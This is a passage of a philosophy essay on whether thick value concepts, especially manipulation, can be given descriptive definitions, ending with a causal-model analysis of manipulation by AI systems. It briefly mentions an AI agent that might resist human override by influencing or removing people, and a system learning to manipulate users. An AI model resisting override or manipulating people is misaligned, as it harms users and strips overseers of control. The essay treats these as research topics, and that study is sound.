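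Nobody supposes that people are born with such a list, but Tsu's remaining answer, which he takes from McDowell, is that shared human reactions could play the same part. On this view, people apply a value term in the same way because they share a "form of life", Wittgenstein's phrase for a common background of interests, feelings and habits. In Tsu's example, an elderly man in a colourful costume dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer recognises this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice what they have in common and still not know why anyone calls them pious. Of Tsu's answers, this is the strongest objection to the argument from learning, because it explains how people could agree about new cases even if the acts had no simple pattern. It doesn't show that the acts lack such a pattern, but McDowell claimed only that they need not have one.

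Jackson, Pettit and Smith anticipated this move. On the view they call "restricted particularism", right acts are united by their effect on us. They concede that this would be a descriptive pattern of a kind, but object that people in moral arguments usually point to similarities between the acts, not between their own reactions. López de Sa thinks the view can accommodate this. He uses David Lewis's proposal that something is good if and only if we are disposed to value it under suitably reflective conditions, where "we" means the speaker and people relevantly like her. People in a moral argument presuppose that they are alike in this way, so they can sensibly demand an explanation when someone judges two similar acts differently. Such a definition would be descriptive but inconvenient for a designer, because to apply it to a new case she would have to find out how people would react on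 reflection, which she could not work out from the causal structure of the act.

The claim that a concept "has a pattern" can therefore mean several things:

| Claim | What it means for the ten features | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A correct sorting exists | One of the 2^1024^ sortings is right | Supervenience on those features |
| The sorting is compressible | A rule much shorter than 1,024 verdicts generates it | Finding such a rule, or evidence that one exists |
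| People can learn it | Someone who has seen a sample gets the other cases right | People's success with new cases |
| Someone can state it | A written rule, in terms of the features, gives every verdict | Writing the rule and testing it |

A formal definition needs a pattern that someone can state. With only ten yes-or-no features, a designer could store all 1,024 verdicts instead of a rule, but thirty features give more than a billion combinations, and somebody would have to judge each one. Real situations also don't come with a fixed list of features. Richard Holton holds that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. If he is right, a designer could explain any given verdict but could not write a finite definition that covers every one.

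### Words that evaluate nothing

So people's ability to use value terms is weak evidence that anyone could define them. Väyrynen asks whether definitions of these terms fail because the terms are evaluative. He thinks descriptions probably can't fully capture "painful", a psychological term and not an evaluative one, just as they supposedly can't capture "cruel".

He finds another example in morphology, the branch of biology that studies the forms of organisms. A bodily structure can keep its role in development while the underlying genes and molecules change. Knocking out a gene may make no difference because other genes do the same job, while removing a particular group of cells may badly disrupt development. The instances of a morphological concept may therefore have nothing in common that biologists could describe without morphological terms. Väyrynen adds that philosophers have notoriously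 struggled to give necessary and sufficient conditions even for "horse" and "red".

His explanation is that many words have extensions that nobody can capture without using the word itself or something close to it. "Cruel" may be one of these words whether or not it is evaluative. Dancy had suggested that the phenomenon occurs across a wider class of concepts whose point depends on some human interest. "Funny" and "tasty" might be examples. Väyrynen replies that morphological concepts don't reflect an interest of this sort, and "painful" doesn't seem to either.

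"Horse" and "red" illustrate weak shapelessness at most. Zoologists can pick out horses by their ancestry, and an engineer can measure the light a surface reflects and use a model of the human eye to predict whether people will call it red. "Painful" is a better candidate for strong shapelessness, although Väyrynen says only that, for all he knows, psychological terms may or may not be shapeless.

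Väyrynen uses the comparison to pose a dilemma for philosophers who draw conclusions about ethics from shapelessness. If shapelessness also occurs outside ethics, it is unclear why it should have special consequences there. Functionalists, for example, hold that a state is a pain because of what causes it and what it causes, so they can easily accept that pains have nothing physical in common. If defenders of shapelessness instead claim that it is peculiar to value, they need evidence for that, and the outrunning they cite has a more general explanation. Väyrynen thinks the outrunning supports at most a modest non-reductionism, according to which cruelty can't be reduced to anything describable without the concept of cruelty.

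The functionalist's answer should also interest people who use causal models. Pains could be shapeless at the level of nerves and chemicals and still share a causal role. Similarly, a concept that no list of words and gestures can capture might have a pattern at the level of causes and goals, though this has to be settled separately for each concept.

Väyrynen considers an objection on behalf of quietists, who hold that a practice such as moral judgment need only meet its own standards and requires no outside justification. A quietist such as McDowell, who also applied the rule-following considerations to arithmetic, might gladly accept that shapelessness is everywhere and draw the same conclusions about arithmetic and biology as about ethics.

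Väyrynen answers that quietism and shapelessness are separate issues. Quietists usually want to make room for a moderate realism, but people who reject realism about some subject can also accept that its terms are shapeless. Biologists and philosophers have argued about reduction in biology without asking whether an outsider could detect morphological kinds. He adds that even if the objection succeeded, anyone who wanted the conclusions about ethics would have to be a quietist about almost everything. That is a good reply to most defenders of shapelessness, who have shown no sign of wanting to go so far. It doesn't help someone who needs a definition, since both sides accept that descriptions from outside may be inadequate.

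### Fixing the context

Väyrynen does give her some grounds for hope elsewhere in the paper. Many evaluative words depend on context, as "old" does. A redwood and a bumblebee can both be old at very different ages, so a list of old things from different contexts looks as if it has no pattern. Within one context, though, the old things all exceed a certain age.

"Selfish" may work the same way. Suppose it means preferring one's own happiness to a larger amount of happiness for others, and the context determines how much larger. Then everything that counts as selfish in that context exceeds the same threshold, and an observer could check this without using the concept of selfishness. Words that combine several qualities are harder, but Väyrynen thinks they may be manageable too. If the members of a hiring committee agree that a good philosopher needs originality and clarity, and that these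 matter more than rigour, they have a decent chance of predicting which other candidates qualify.

This seems right, and it suggests that a designer might do better with a definition for one setting than with one for all settings. But somebody still has to set the threshold, and Väyrynen acknowledges that people can disagree about it. A definition that covered every setting would need a rule that assigned a threshold to each, and that rule, like the original word, could need another exception for each new setting. The committee's agreement also relies on words like "originality" and "clarity", which may be evaluative themselves.

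### An evaluation inside the definition

An evaluation that has slipped into a definition in this way is easy to miss. Philippa Foot proposed that behaviour is rude when it causes offence by indicating lack of respect. Eklund (2011), in *What are Thick Concepts?*, asks whether the offence must be actual or justifiable. If it must be actual, the definition arguably gets cases wrong, since some people take offence for no reason and others put up with anything. If it must be justifiable, the definition is no longer descriptive.

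Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, deliberately include evaluation in their analysis. They accept that nobody can work out what a word like "courageous" applies to without making evaluations, but they deny that this prevents an analysis into thin concepts and description.

They suggest that some thick words specify only a general type of feature, as in the analysis of "tactful" based on their work. On this kind of analysis, a distribution is just if it is good and has certain features that belong to it as a distribution and make any distribution with them good. The analysis doesn't name the features. An egalitarian thinks the relevant one is equality, while someone else thinks it is proportion to merit, and the two can disagree about whether a particular distribution is just while using the same concept. The description still rules out calling a generous act towards a stranger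 distributively just.

Allan Gibbard gave an earlier analysis of this kind, and Dancy objected that any amount of descriptive meaning is enough to be the whole meaning of some term. Elstein and Hurka agree that the descriptive part of "distributively just" has its own extension. But that extension is the set of all distributions, just and unjust, so it differs from the extension of "distributively just" itself.

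For virtues and vices, they add a second evaluation inside the description. A courageous act is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than the harm. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous because the survival of Greek civilisation was worth more than their lives, whereas a man who risks his life to keep a robber from taking a nickel is foolhardy. Integrity likewise involves sticking to a goal that is worth something, so someone who devotes himself to his beer-mat collection while the Nazis take power around him doesn't show it.

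The same device deals with two objections that Hilary Putnam raised against defining cruelty as causing deep suffering. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain but weren't normally cruel. And someone who debauches a young person to keep her from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels pain. Elstein and Hurka reply that cruelty involves causing some evil out of a desire for it or with indifference to it. The surgeons didn't have that attitude, and the loss of a great talent is an evil or close to one.

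A designer could use parts of these analyses. A program might check whether an agent knowingly accepted a risk, or whether she was indifferent to the harm she caused. To finish the test for courage, it would also have to compare what she risked with what she hoped to achieve, and the analysis contains no descriptive procedure for that. Counting the lives lost and saved would work for many rescues, but not for an employee who wrecks her career in a purely symbolic protest against her company. Elstein and Hurka say that people who see great value in symbolic acts may call her courageous, and that people who don't will call her foolhardy. Any number the programmer assigns to the protest's value will favour one of these views.

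Elstein and Hurka think that some property always determines what a thick term applies to. If equality is what makes distributions good, for instance, then the just distributions are exactly the equal ones. A descriptive definition of "just" would therefore exist, but finding it would first require settling what makes distributions good. They also assume that acts with the same non-moral properties deserve the same moral verdict, which McDowell denied. They point out that if thin concepts can't be codified, thick concepts analysed in terms of them can't be either.

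The reduction could still save a designer some work. Elstein and Hurka argue that the same concept of goodness appears in courage, integrity and benevolence, so one account of what is good would serve for all of them. They find it hard to believe that each virtue has its own standard of goodness, which people grasp only by making judgments about that virtue, because someone could then know that a goal is worth dying for without knowing whether it is worth sticking to.

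A word that carries no evaluation can be just as hard to define. Väyrynen thinks "cruel" and "selfish" may not be evaluative in meaning, and that speakers may only presume that cruel or selfish acts are bad. Even then, there might be no way to specify exactly which acts are cruel without using the word. Proving that manipulation is a purely descriptive concept would therefore not show that anyone can define it. We may still be able to state some of the conditions for applying a concept we can't fully define. Eklund remarks that even if nobody can analyse knowledge into simpler concepts, it may still be part of the concept that whatever a person knows is true.

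## Is manipulation a thick concept?

Someone who says that Iago manipulated Othello is normally criticising Iago. The criticism may be part of what the word means, or it may come from what people already think about tricking a friend into murder. A moralized definition makes wrongness or badness part of the meaning. The simplest version would define manipulation as wrongful influence other than coercion, just as some people define murder as wrongful homicide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers want a definition like that. Philosophers can instead link manipulation to something that people have independent reasons to object to, such as deception, which would explain the word's critical tone without making manipulation wrong by definition.

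### Reasons to think it is thick

Felicia Ackerman noted that several features people associate with manipulation, such as deceptiveness and using others for one's own benefit, are prima facie immoral, meaning wrong unless something about the situation removes the objection. Jongepier and Klenk take this to suggest one way manipulation could be a thick concept. Understanding the concept would include understanding that manipulation is bad, as understanding kindness includes understanding that kindness is good.

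Ackerman's observation doesn't establish that much. Tax evasion also has features that are prima facie immoral, but "tax evasion" could still be a plain legal description. Her list of features connected with manipulation includes unethicalness, shrewdness and pressure, among others, but she held that none of them is necessary, so on her view an act can be manipulative without being unethical.

Marcia Baron gives better support for the view that manipulation is a thick concept. She treats manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, an excess in how much, how, when and for what ends a person tries to influence others. A host who doesn't try to stop a drunk guest from driving home is at the opposite extreme. To call influence excessive, one has to judge how much is appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people can also go too far by coercing others, or by pressing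 good arguments on someone who has asked them to stop. Baron's account may capture the evaluative side of a thick concept, but it needs more descriptive content to distinguish manipulation from other kinds of excessive influence.

A concept can be thick even if some of its instances are justified overall. Suppose an FBI interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most people would approve, but the manipulation could still be pro tanto wrong, meaning that it counts against the act even though something else outweighs it. If the interrogator ought to prefer an equally effective method that involved no manipulation and nothing else as bad, there is still an objection to manipulating her. Similarly, a cruel remark might on rare occasions be the right thing to say, but its cruelty would still count against it.

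Baron also thinks that manipulation is sometimes not objectionable at all. A footballer who sends a goalkeeper the wrong way has not even a slight moral reason to play differently. If this is manipulation, it is harder than the interrogator case to reconcile with the view that manipulation is a thick concept, because the footballer does no wrong that other considerations could outweigh.

### What "it was manipulative" explains

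Allen Wood argued that manipulation is not a thick concept, citing how people use the word in moral explanations. If someone asks what is morally wrong with social media, "it manipulates people" sounds like an informative answer. But if manipulation just meant a wrongful kind of influence, the answer would add little to what the questioner had already assumed, that social media influences people wrongfully.

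This is a good objection to a fully moralized definition, but it is weaker against thickness. Cruelty is a standard example of a thick concept, yet "it was cruel" explains why a remark was wrong, because the descriptive part of the concept can provide the explanation. Jongepier and Klenk grant that "it manipulates people" would still be informative in this way if manipulation were thick, although the negative evaluation would add nothing. Someone who hears that a website manipulates its users learns that the problem isn't, for example, that it sells their addresses.

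Wood also recommended using words like "manipulation" in a non-moralized sense, to refer to objective facts that give reasons for condemning an act. He thought this would help people argue better about morality. A designer can follow his advice, but if ordinary speakers use the word in a moralized sense, her definition may not cover the same acts that they call manipulation.

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) says most philosophers think the features that make manipulation wrong, when it is wrong, can be defined in non-moral terms. She disagrees, and argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. If so, "it was manipulative" would at best point towards the real explanation, and Wood could infer little from the fact that people find the remark informative. Gibert still has to show that every clearly wrongful case infringes a right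 that we have independent reason to recognise.

### The heckler, the novelist and the electoral map

The case of the politician who needles a heckler into discrediting himself challenges thickness more directly, because people may applaud the politician and still call what he did manipulation. A defender of thickness can answer that provoking the heckler was slightly wrong, but that avoiding force outweighed this. That seems plausible, since winning the crowd over with a good argument would have been better.

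The example of artists is harder to explain away. A novelist who arranges her chapters so that readers will cry at a death does nothing wrong. Jongepier and Klenk think that artists may show that manipulation is sometimes not even pro tanto wrong. But readers who admire the novel will probably call it "moving" and keep "manipulative" for books they resent. Cohen describes a kitschy film that piles up melodramatic tragedies to extort tears, which may be manipulative because the emotions are faulty. If people choose between "moving" and "manipulative" by asking whether the tears are warranted, they are using an evaluation to decide where the word applies.

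Other neutral uses of the word are weaker evidence. Pilots manipulate controls and scientists manipulate variables, but Cohen distinguishes this sense of handling things from the sense of influencing people's minds, which first appeared in English in 1828.

Whitfield (2022) gives an explicitly non-moralized account in *On the concept of political manipulation*. His cases include a lobbying group that makes its marketing look like utility bills, a voter who misreports her preferences in a ranked ballot to get a better result, and a committee that redraws an electoral map to confine the opposition's support to fewer districts. He expects readers to disagree about whether these acts are legitimate, but argues that they are all manipulation. On his definition, manipulators intentionally try to get someone to want or do something other than what they believe that person wills, using methods that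 obscure their intentions and let them deny those intentions.

A supporter and an opponent of the new map could apply this definition in the same way, as we would expect if the concept were descriptive. Their agreement would also be compatible with the concept being thick, since the supporter might think the map a slightly dirty means to a good end. The definition may not cover every case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone makes no secret of what he wants.

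Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He thinks manipulation includes many of the small non-rational influences that calm people's insecurities and smooth over awkward moments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the concept may be fuzzy enough to allow this, but that a neutral definition leaves out something people usually mean by the word. Jongepier and Klenk describe a compromise in which manipulation isn't strictly a thick concept but is usually bad.

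### What surveys could add

An experiment could test whether moral verdicts affect what people call manipulation by having two groups read about a man who sulks until a colleague swaps shifts with him. One group would learn that he wants to visit his sick mother, and the other that he wants to go to the races. If the second group called the sulking manipulative more often, that would be some evidence that manipulation is a thick concept. It would not be conclusive, because the second group might also assume that the man was slyer.

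Murray and Lombrozo (2017) studied the reverse effect, how manipulation changes moral verdicts. The first of their seven experiments replicated the finding that people hold a manipulated person less responsible for what she does. The other six tested which feature of manipulation causes this, and bypassing the person's mental states had the largest effect. This suggests that the idea of bypassing matters to ordinary moral judgment, but it doesn't show that disapproval makes people more likely to use the word "manipulation".

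*Lay Theories of Manipulation* (Khon, Johnson and Hang, 2021) links consumers' belief that marketers can easily manipulate them to a stronger motivation to make sense of things. Differences in how readily people see manipulation therefore need not come from their moral views. Jongepier and Klenk also doubt how much we can learn about the nature of manipulation from surveys of laypeople, especially if it is a technical concept that takes some expertise to grasp.

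### Influence that bypasses or subverts reason

The most popular definition of manipulation that doesn't refer to wrongness goes back to Lawrence Stern, who in 1974 described manipulation as subverting or bypassing another person's rational or moral capacities. An influence bypasses reason if it works without engaging the person's reasoning, like a message whispered to someone falling asleep. It subverts reason if it engages that reasoning but makes it go wrong, as when a salesman presents a correlation as proof of a cause. Cohen calls the definition crude but thinks it covers a surprising range of cases.

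Bypassing reason is not sufficient for manipulation. The applicant's suit and a smile at a clerk both bypass reason, but neither is manipulation. Cohen adds that "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a cynical remark, depending on how the speaker delivers it. If all influence through delivery counted as bypassing reason, and bypassing reason were sufficient, all language would be manipulation.

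Subverting reason is not necessary for manipulation either. In a case from Moti Gorin, Jacques is convinced that without God his life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, presents him with the best arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James has manipulated him, although Jacques's reasoning worked as it should. In another example of manipulation, from Anne Barnhill, a couple are discussing whether to go camping when one of them asks the children if they want to go. The children cheer, and the reluctant parent sensibly decides that a camping trip is better than disappointing them.

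Some of Cohen's counterexamples are less convincing. A shrewd beggar waits until a father is buying expensive chocolates in front of his children, then asks him for money. The father often gives to charity and acts on his own values, but Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated him. Someone could reply that the beggar just has good timing. Cohen accepts that people will disagree about some of his examples. Even without those examples, the definition would have trouble with Jacques and the camping trip.

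Gorin's own definition takes the influencer's motives into account. On his view, a person manipulates someone if he deliberately influences her to do something, without coercing her, and at least one of these conditions holds:

1. He believes that she lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. He believes that she has sufficient reason, but her reason is not what motivates him.
3. Her reason does motivate him, but he deliberately leads her to act on a different one.
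4. He uses a means of influence that doesn't reliably track reasons.

James now counts as a manipulator because he wants the inheritance. But the fourth condition also applies to someone who gives a discouraged colleague a friendly pat on the shoulder, which Cohen thinks is plainly not manipulation.

Cohen also describes two versions of a conversation about a party. David tells Dina that she could meet useful people there, which is true and a good reason for her to go, but he really hopes she will bring a friend he is interested in. In the first version, Dina has asked for his advice, and Cohen sees no manipulation. In the second, David approaches Dina, knowing that she is interested in him, and Cohen thinks he manipulates her. Gorin's second condition seems to hold in both versions. Nothing in the definition explains why it matters who started the conversation, so Cohen concludes that people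 must already have some grasp of manipulation to apply the definition correctly. This is a small instance of outrunning, since the verdict depends on a fact that is not in the definition.

### Fitting emotions and faulty influences

Noggle's theory handles the pat on the shoulder better. He holds that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms or ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's mental states fall short of them. False beliefs fall short, as do emotions that aren't appropriate to the situation. Non-rational influence is not manipulative if it is meant to improve the other person's grasp of the facts. A frightening film about texting while driving therefore needn't manipulate drivers who underestimate the danger.

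However, deciding whether an emotion is appropriate can require a moral judgment. Suppose a striking worker tries to make a colleague feel guilty about crossing a picket line. If crossing it is wrong, the guilt may be fitting and the striker may not be manipulating the colleague. If there is nothing wrong with crossing it, the guilt is unwarranted and the appeal looks like a guilt trip. If the test is whether the guilt is really fitting, anyone applying it has to judge whether crossing the picket line is wrong.

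In Noggle's 1996 version, the test is whether the influencer himself regards the mental state as faulty. An observer can report what the striker thinks about picket lines without having an opinion about them, so this version avoids the problem. But it implies that a fanatic who sincerely believes everyone around him should feel guilty does not manipulate them by making them feel guilty. It also has trouble with Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She seems to be manipulating them into feeling guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, require the mental state to be objectively faulty, which deals with the fanatic but brings back the question about strikes.

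Noggle's definition is not moralized, because "inappropriate" doesn't mean "immoral". But a non-moralized definition can still contain evaluations, and McDowell's argument was about evaluation in general, so it can apply even to a definition that leaves out wrongness.

Cohen also argues that an influence can be manipulative even if it produces exactly the right mental state. For example, a friend may be manipulative in how she makes someone feel guilty, even if he deserves to feel that way. Conversely, wearing a suit to an interview creates a better impression than the evidence warrants, but Noggle himself doubts that it deserves to be called manipulation.

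Sunstein's working definition may exclude the suit. He counts influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Cohen thinks that prevailing norms determine what is sufficient, and that these norms depend on a "form of life" that no definition can capture.

These norms need not be evaluative in the way "fitting" is. An anthropologist can record that interviewers expect a suit without approving of suits, and so could Theo, the outsider in McDowell's thought experiment. A definition could therefore refer to local expectations and remain descriptive. But expectations vary between relationships and situations, and Cohen thinks the relevant factors are endless. If he is right, it might be impossible to describe manipulation completely, even if it is not an evaluative concept.

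In 2020, Noggle extended his theory to cover pressure. He argued that nagging and emotional blackmail work by getting people to act akratically, meaning against their own better judgment, so the victims make a mistake just as victims of trickery do. Akrasia may be easier to define descriptively than a fitting emotion, because the definition compares a person's choice with her own view of what is best. But Cohen uses the parent who agrees to the camping trip as a counterexample, because that parent makes no such mistake.

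### Operating someone like a machine

Cohen's (2025) own theory, in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, does not give necessary and sufficient conditions for manipulation. He argues that rational and non-rational influence are often so entangled that it makes little sense to identify manipulation by separating them. As the features of an influence gradually change, people reach a threshold at which they start to perceive it as manipulation. They see one person as operating another like a machine, a metaphor he calls "mechanification". He holds that this perception constitutes the concept of manipulation.

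In *Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) gives ten criteria that help to make an influence manipulative. They are the kind of intention the influencer has, the intensity of that intention, getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, bypassing or subverting rational control, a lack of transparency, the effect on the target, whether the influencer acts for his own sake, making the target a pawn in a grand plan, and how little one would expect such influence in the situation. No criterion is necessary, but an influence that meets more of them is closer to the prototype. Iago meets nearly all of them. The applicant acts for his own sake, but he doesn't meet the last criterion because the panel expects him to wear a suit.

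Cohen intends this account to be purely descriptive. He was prepared to consider a moralized concept if he couldn't find a descriptive one, but he thinks he has found one. Most of the criteria do concern psychology and expectations, though "exploiting" and "subverting" may need rewording. The perception of a person as a machine is less clearly free of evaluation. It might be like seeing a face in a cloud, or it might depend on a sense of how people ought to treat each other. Several philosophers think manipulation is wrong precisely because it treats people as things, but Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, rejects the claim that it always shows disrespect.

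Even if the theory is descriptive, Cohen's list of criteria narrows the search for a rule that a program could apply but doesn't supply one. He leaves it to perception to determine which combinations of criteria qualify. If each of the ten criteria were a yes-or-no matter, there would be 1,024 combinations, as with the ten features of a cruel remark. Even if meeting a criterion could only ever count towards manipulation, there would be at least 2^252^ ways of sorting the combinations, a number with 76 digits. Exactly five criteria are met in 252 of the combinations, and a rule could accept everything with six or more, reject everything with four or fewer, and divide those 252 in any way. If only the number of criteria met mattered, there would be just ten rules, one for each threshold from one to ten.

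### A loose family of cases

Ackerman had already suggested that manipulation has what William Alston called "combinatorial vagueness". A term is vague in this way if several conditions bear on whether it applies, but we can't sharply separate the combinations of conditions that are sufficient or necessary from those that are not. Christian Coons and Michael Weber likewise wonder whether manipulation lacks core features that unify all its cases.

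Jongepier and Klenk think there are core cases, such as Iago's treatment of Othello, but they leave open whether these share a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Other cases might count as manipulation because they bear a family resemblance to the core ones. Jongepier and Klenk borrow a comparison with mountains from Sophie Grace Chappell, who used it to explain the concept of an epiphany. No precise definition separates mountains from hills, but geologists still study mountains.

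A concept can have a vague border without being shapeless. "Mountain" has a vague border, but height and steepness largely explain why Everest is a mountain and a molehill isn't. Defenders of shapelessness think that a further fact can turn even a clear case of kindness into a clear case of cruelty. David's advice to Dina is more like the kindness case, if Cohen is right that it becomes manipulative when David starts the conversation and knows that she is interested in him.

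Jongepier and Klenk argue that if the family view is right and no element is common to all manipulation, no single moral reason can count against every case. They suggest that sulking to get one's way is always bad while comforting a friend is fine, though both are arguably manipulative. A defender of thickness could reply that manipulative acts share only their badness, just as brave acts might share only their bravery. But then comforting a friend would have to be either slightly bad or not manipulation.

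The family might also have only two branches. In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that joining two accounts with "or" doesn't explain why both are forms of the same thing. As with jade, a designer who has a test for each branch doesn't need that explanation. Barnhill thinks applied ethics often doesn't need an agreed definition, because people can identify the feature of an influence that led someone to call it manipulative and ask whether that feature is objectionable. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* similarly examines incentives, intent, covertness and harm separately.

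### What each answer implies for shapelessness

If manipulation is a thick concept, McDowell's argument applies to it, but so do the objections to that argument. On an analysis like Elstein and Hurka's, manipulation might mean influence that is bad because of some unspecified feature of how it affects a person's decisions. Manipulation would then be shapeless only in the weak sense, but defining it would require settling what makes such influence bad.

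If manipulation is a purely descriptive concept, McDowell's argument gives no direct reason to think it is shapeless, although Väyrynen's examples suggest that it could still resist definition. If the concept is non-moralized but depends on evaluations such as "fitting", those evaluations might be shapeless, and a definition would have to replace them with descriptions.

Even if manipulation is a loose family, it may still have a pattern of many non-evaluative features with different weights. If so, it is not shapeless in the strong sense. Neither combinatorial vagueness nor the failure of the definitions philosophers have tried so far rules out such a pattern.

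The examples of the heckler and the artists make it unlikely that manipulation is wrong by definition, but Noggle's theory shows that a definition that leaves out wrongness can easily still rely on evaluative judgments. This problem is smallest when the manipulator lies, because whether he believes what he says is a factual question. It is greater when he influences someone through guilt or fear, because the definition then has to distinguish guilt and fear that fit the situation from guilt and fear that don't.

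## How far a causal definition of manipulation can go

An instrumental control incentive cannot define manipulation on its own, because the path it requires is present in all four test cases, including the applicant's suit. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger consider what else a definition might need. They sort earlier proposals along four axes (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and ask how researchers could measure each, but they do not claim that the four together define manipulation.

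### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive to change a person's behaviour or state of mind if doing so would raise its reward or lower its loss in training. The directed path in a causal influence diagram already provides a formal test for this. They add that the diagram has to represent the whole training setup, not just the objective, because what a system learns also depends on its data and how far ahead it optimizes. For example, a recommender that optimizes over many steps might get someone addicted, which it could not do in a single step.

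An incentive is not sufficient for manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. The incentive also doesn't determine which method the system would use. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent with a reason to stop people from overriding it might comply with them, make itself indispensable, influence them or remove them, depending on the drawbacks of each option.

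An incentive isn't necessary for manipulation either. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system with random initial settings that, by an enormous coincidence, behaves as manipulatively as possible. A more ordinary example is a language model trained only to predict internet text. Its loss doesn't depend on how readers react, so no causal path runs from its output through a reader's mind to its objective. It can still learn to write manipulatively by imitating that text.

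Intent separates a system that reliably acts on its incentives from one that influences people by accident. Carroll and colleagues define a system as intending a behaviour if we can understand the system as planning how the behaviour affects some objective. Ashton has proposed four conditions for intent: the system had alternatives, it can observe the result, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. To check the third condition, an auditor needs access to the system's model of the world, but a language model has no explicit world model to read. Kenton and others suggest testing the system from the outside by changing how its actions affect the world and seeing whether its behaviour adapts.

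*Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on language models, compares two variants of a task. The agent is permitted to take a certain action in both, but the action is useful in only one. If the agent takes the action more often in that variant, the action's usefulness is affecting what the agent does. An auditor could use the same design to study guilt, by counting how often a system tries to make customers feel guilty when guilt would make them likelier to buy something, and how often it does so when they have already paid.

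Intent is not sufficient for manipulation, since a good teacher also plans how to change her pupils' beliefs. It is less clear whether intent is necessary. Without an intent condition, a definition would include a system that tries random actions during training and once happens to send a covert and harmful message. But adding the condition requires a threshold for how much planning is enough, and researchers have not agreed on one. Marcia Baron holds that people can manipulate others without being aware of any intention to do so, as long as they are pursuing some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it.

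Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Researchers could ask people what they noticed, but people may be mistaken, and the question may prompt them to agree that something happened. Researchers could also measure covertness indirectly by testing how well users understand the system, for example how accurately they can predict its behaviour. By that measure most recommenders are covert, whatever they recommend, so covertness is not sufficient for manipulation.

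Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. The claim about coercion seems wrong. They cite a definition by Allen Wood on which coercion leaves a person only one acceptable choice, but the target of a guilt trip may see exactly what is going on and still be free to refuse. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* gives guilt trips as a classic example of manipulation that people can recognise while it is happening.

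For harm, Carroll and colleagues cite a counterfactual test by Richens and others. An action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Some manipulation may be harmless by this test. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly through inertia, and may harm nobody. Plenty of harmful influence is also not manipulation, such as honest bad news that makes someone unhappy for a year. And whoever applies the test has to decide what "better off" means, and people are bound to disagree about that when the influence is on someone's political beliefs.

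Combining the axes doesn't remove these problems. If a definition requires all four properties, it excludes overt guilt trips and any manipulation that benefits its target. If it requires only incentive and intent, it counts the teacher whose school pays her by exam results as a manipulator.

All this assumes that everyone agrees on the variables. Carroll and colleagues point out that the boundaries between a person's preferences, her beliefs and the AI system itself are unclear, although a causal influence diagram needs a separate node for each. They also describe how true statements can manipulate, as when someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes. One diagram of this case has a path through your beliefs about past crashes, which become more accurate, and another through your fear. A coarser diagram combines both in a single node called "attitude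 to flying", so the graph wouldn't show whether the speaker had informed or frightened you. An AI system may also represent the world in terms unlike ours, in which case its planning may not look like planning to influence a mind, even if it has that result.

### A truthful complaint

An example with invented numbers shows what a causal definition could still miss even if researchers solved these measurement problems and agreed on the variables.

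A sister wants to borrow money from her brother, who missed the opening night of her play. She tells him truthfully how much his absence hurt her, so that he will lend her the money. Let *A* be this message, *G* his feeling guilty and *L* his lending the money. The message raises the probability of guilt from 0.1 to 0.8. He lends with probability 0.5 if he feels guilty and 0.1 if he doesn't, whether or not she has sent the message. The probability of a loan without the message and with it is therefore:

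$$P(L \mid \text{no } A) = 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.14$$

$$P(L \mid A) = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.42$$

The message raises the probability of a loan only through his guilt. If she sent it and his guilt stayed at its old level, the probability would stay at 0.14.

In one version of the story, the brother carelessly forgot about the play. In the other, he was in hospital with appendicitis, and his sister knows it. People often feel guilty about things they couldn't help, so the probabilities can be the same in both versions. The graph, the sister's incentive, her plan, how much her brother knows about what she is doing and how much money he stands to lose are also the same. But his guilt is fitting only if he forgot. On a theory like Noggle's, which treats manipulation as an attempt to produce faulty mental states, she manipulates him only in the hospital version.

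Some people will think she manipulates him in both cases, because she is using her hurt feelings to get money. To avoid this objection, they can replace the loan with an apology and keep the probabilities the same. A sister who tells her forgetful brother that he hurt her, hoping he will apologise, is doing nothing underhand, but trying to make him apologise for having had appendicitis is underhand. A definition that refers only to the message, the guilt, the apology and the probabilities that connect them must classify both versions the same way, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

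By supervenience, the two versions must differ in some non-evaluative way, and here they differ in whether the brother was in hospital. A designer can add a variable *E* that is true if he was, and define the message as manipulative if it works through guilt and *E* is true. But she couldn't have learned from the causal model that she needed *E*, because it makes no difference to how likely he is to feel guilty or to lend; she added it because she already knew that illness is an excuse.

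Another fact can reverse its relevance. Suppose the brother was in hospital for a minor operation that he could have had on any day that month, and he picked the date of the play without thinking of her. Then his guilt is fitting even though *E* is true. The designer can add a variable for whether he had a choice of dates. But if the only other date was a year away and he would have spent that year in pain, he has nothing to feel guilty about even though he had a choice.

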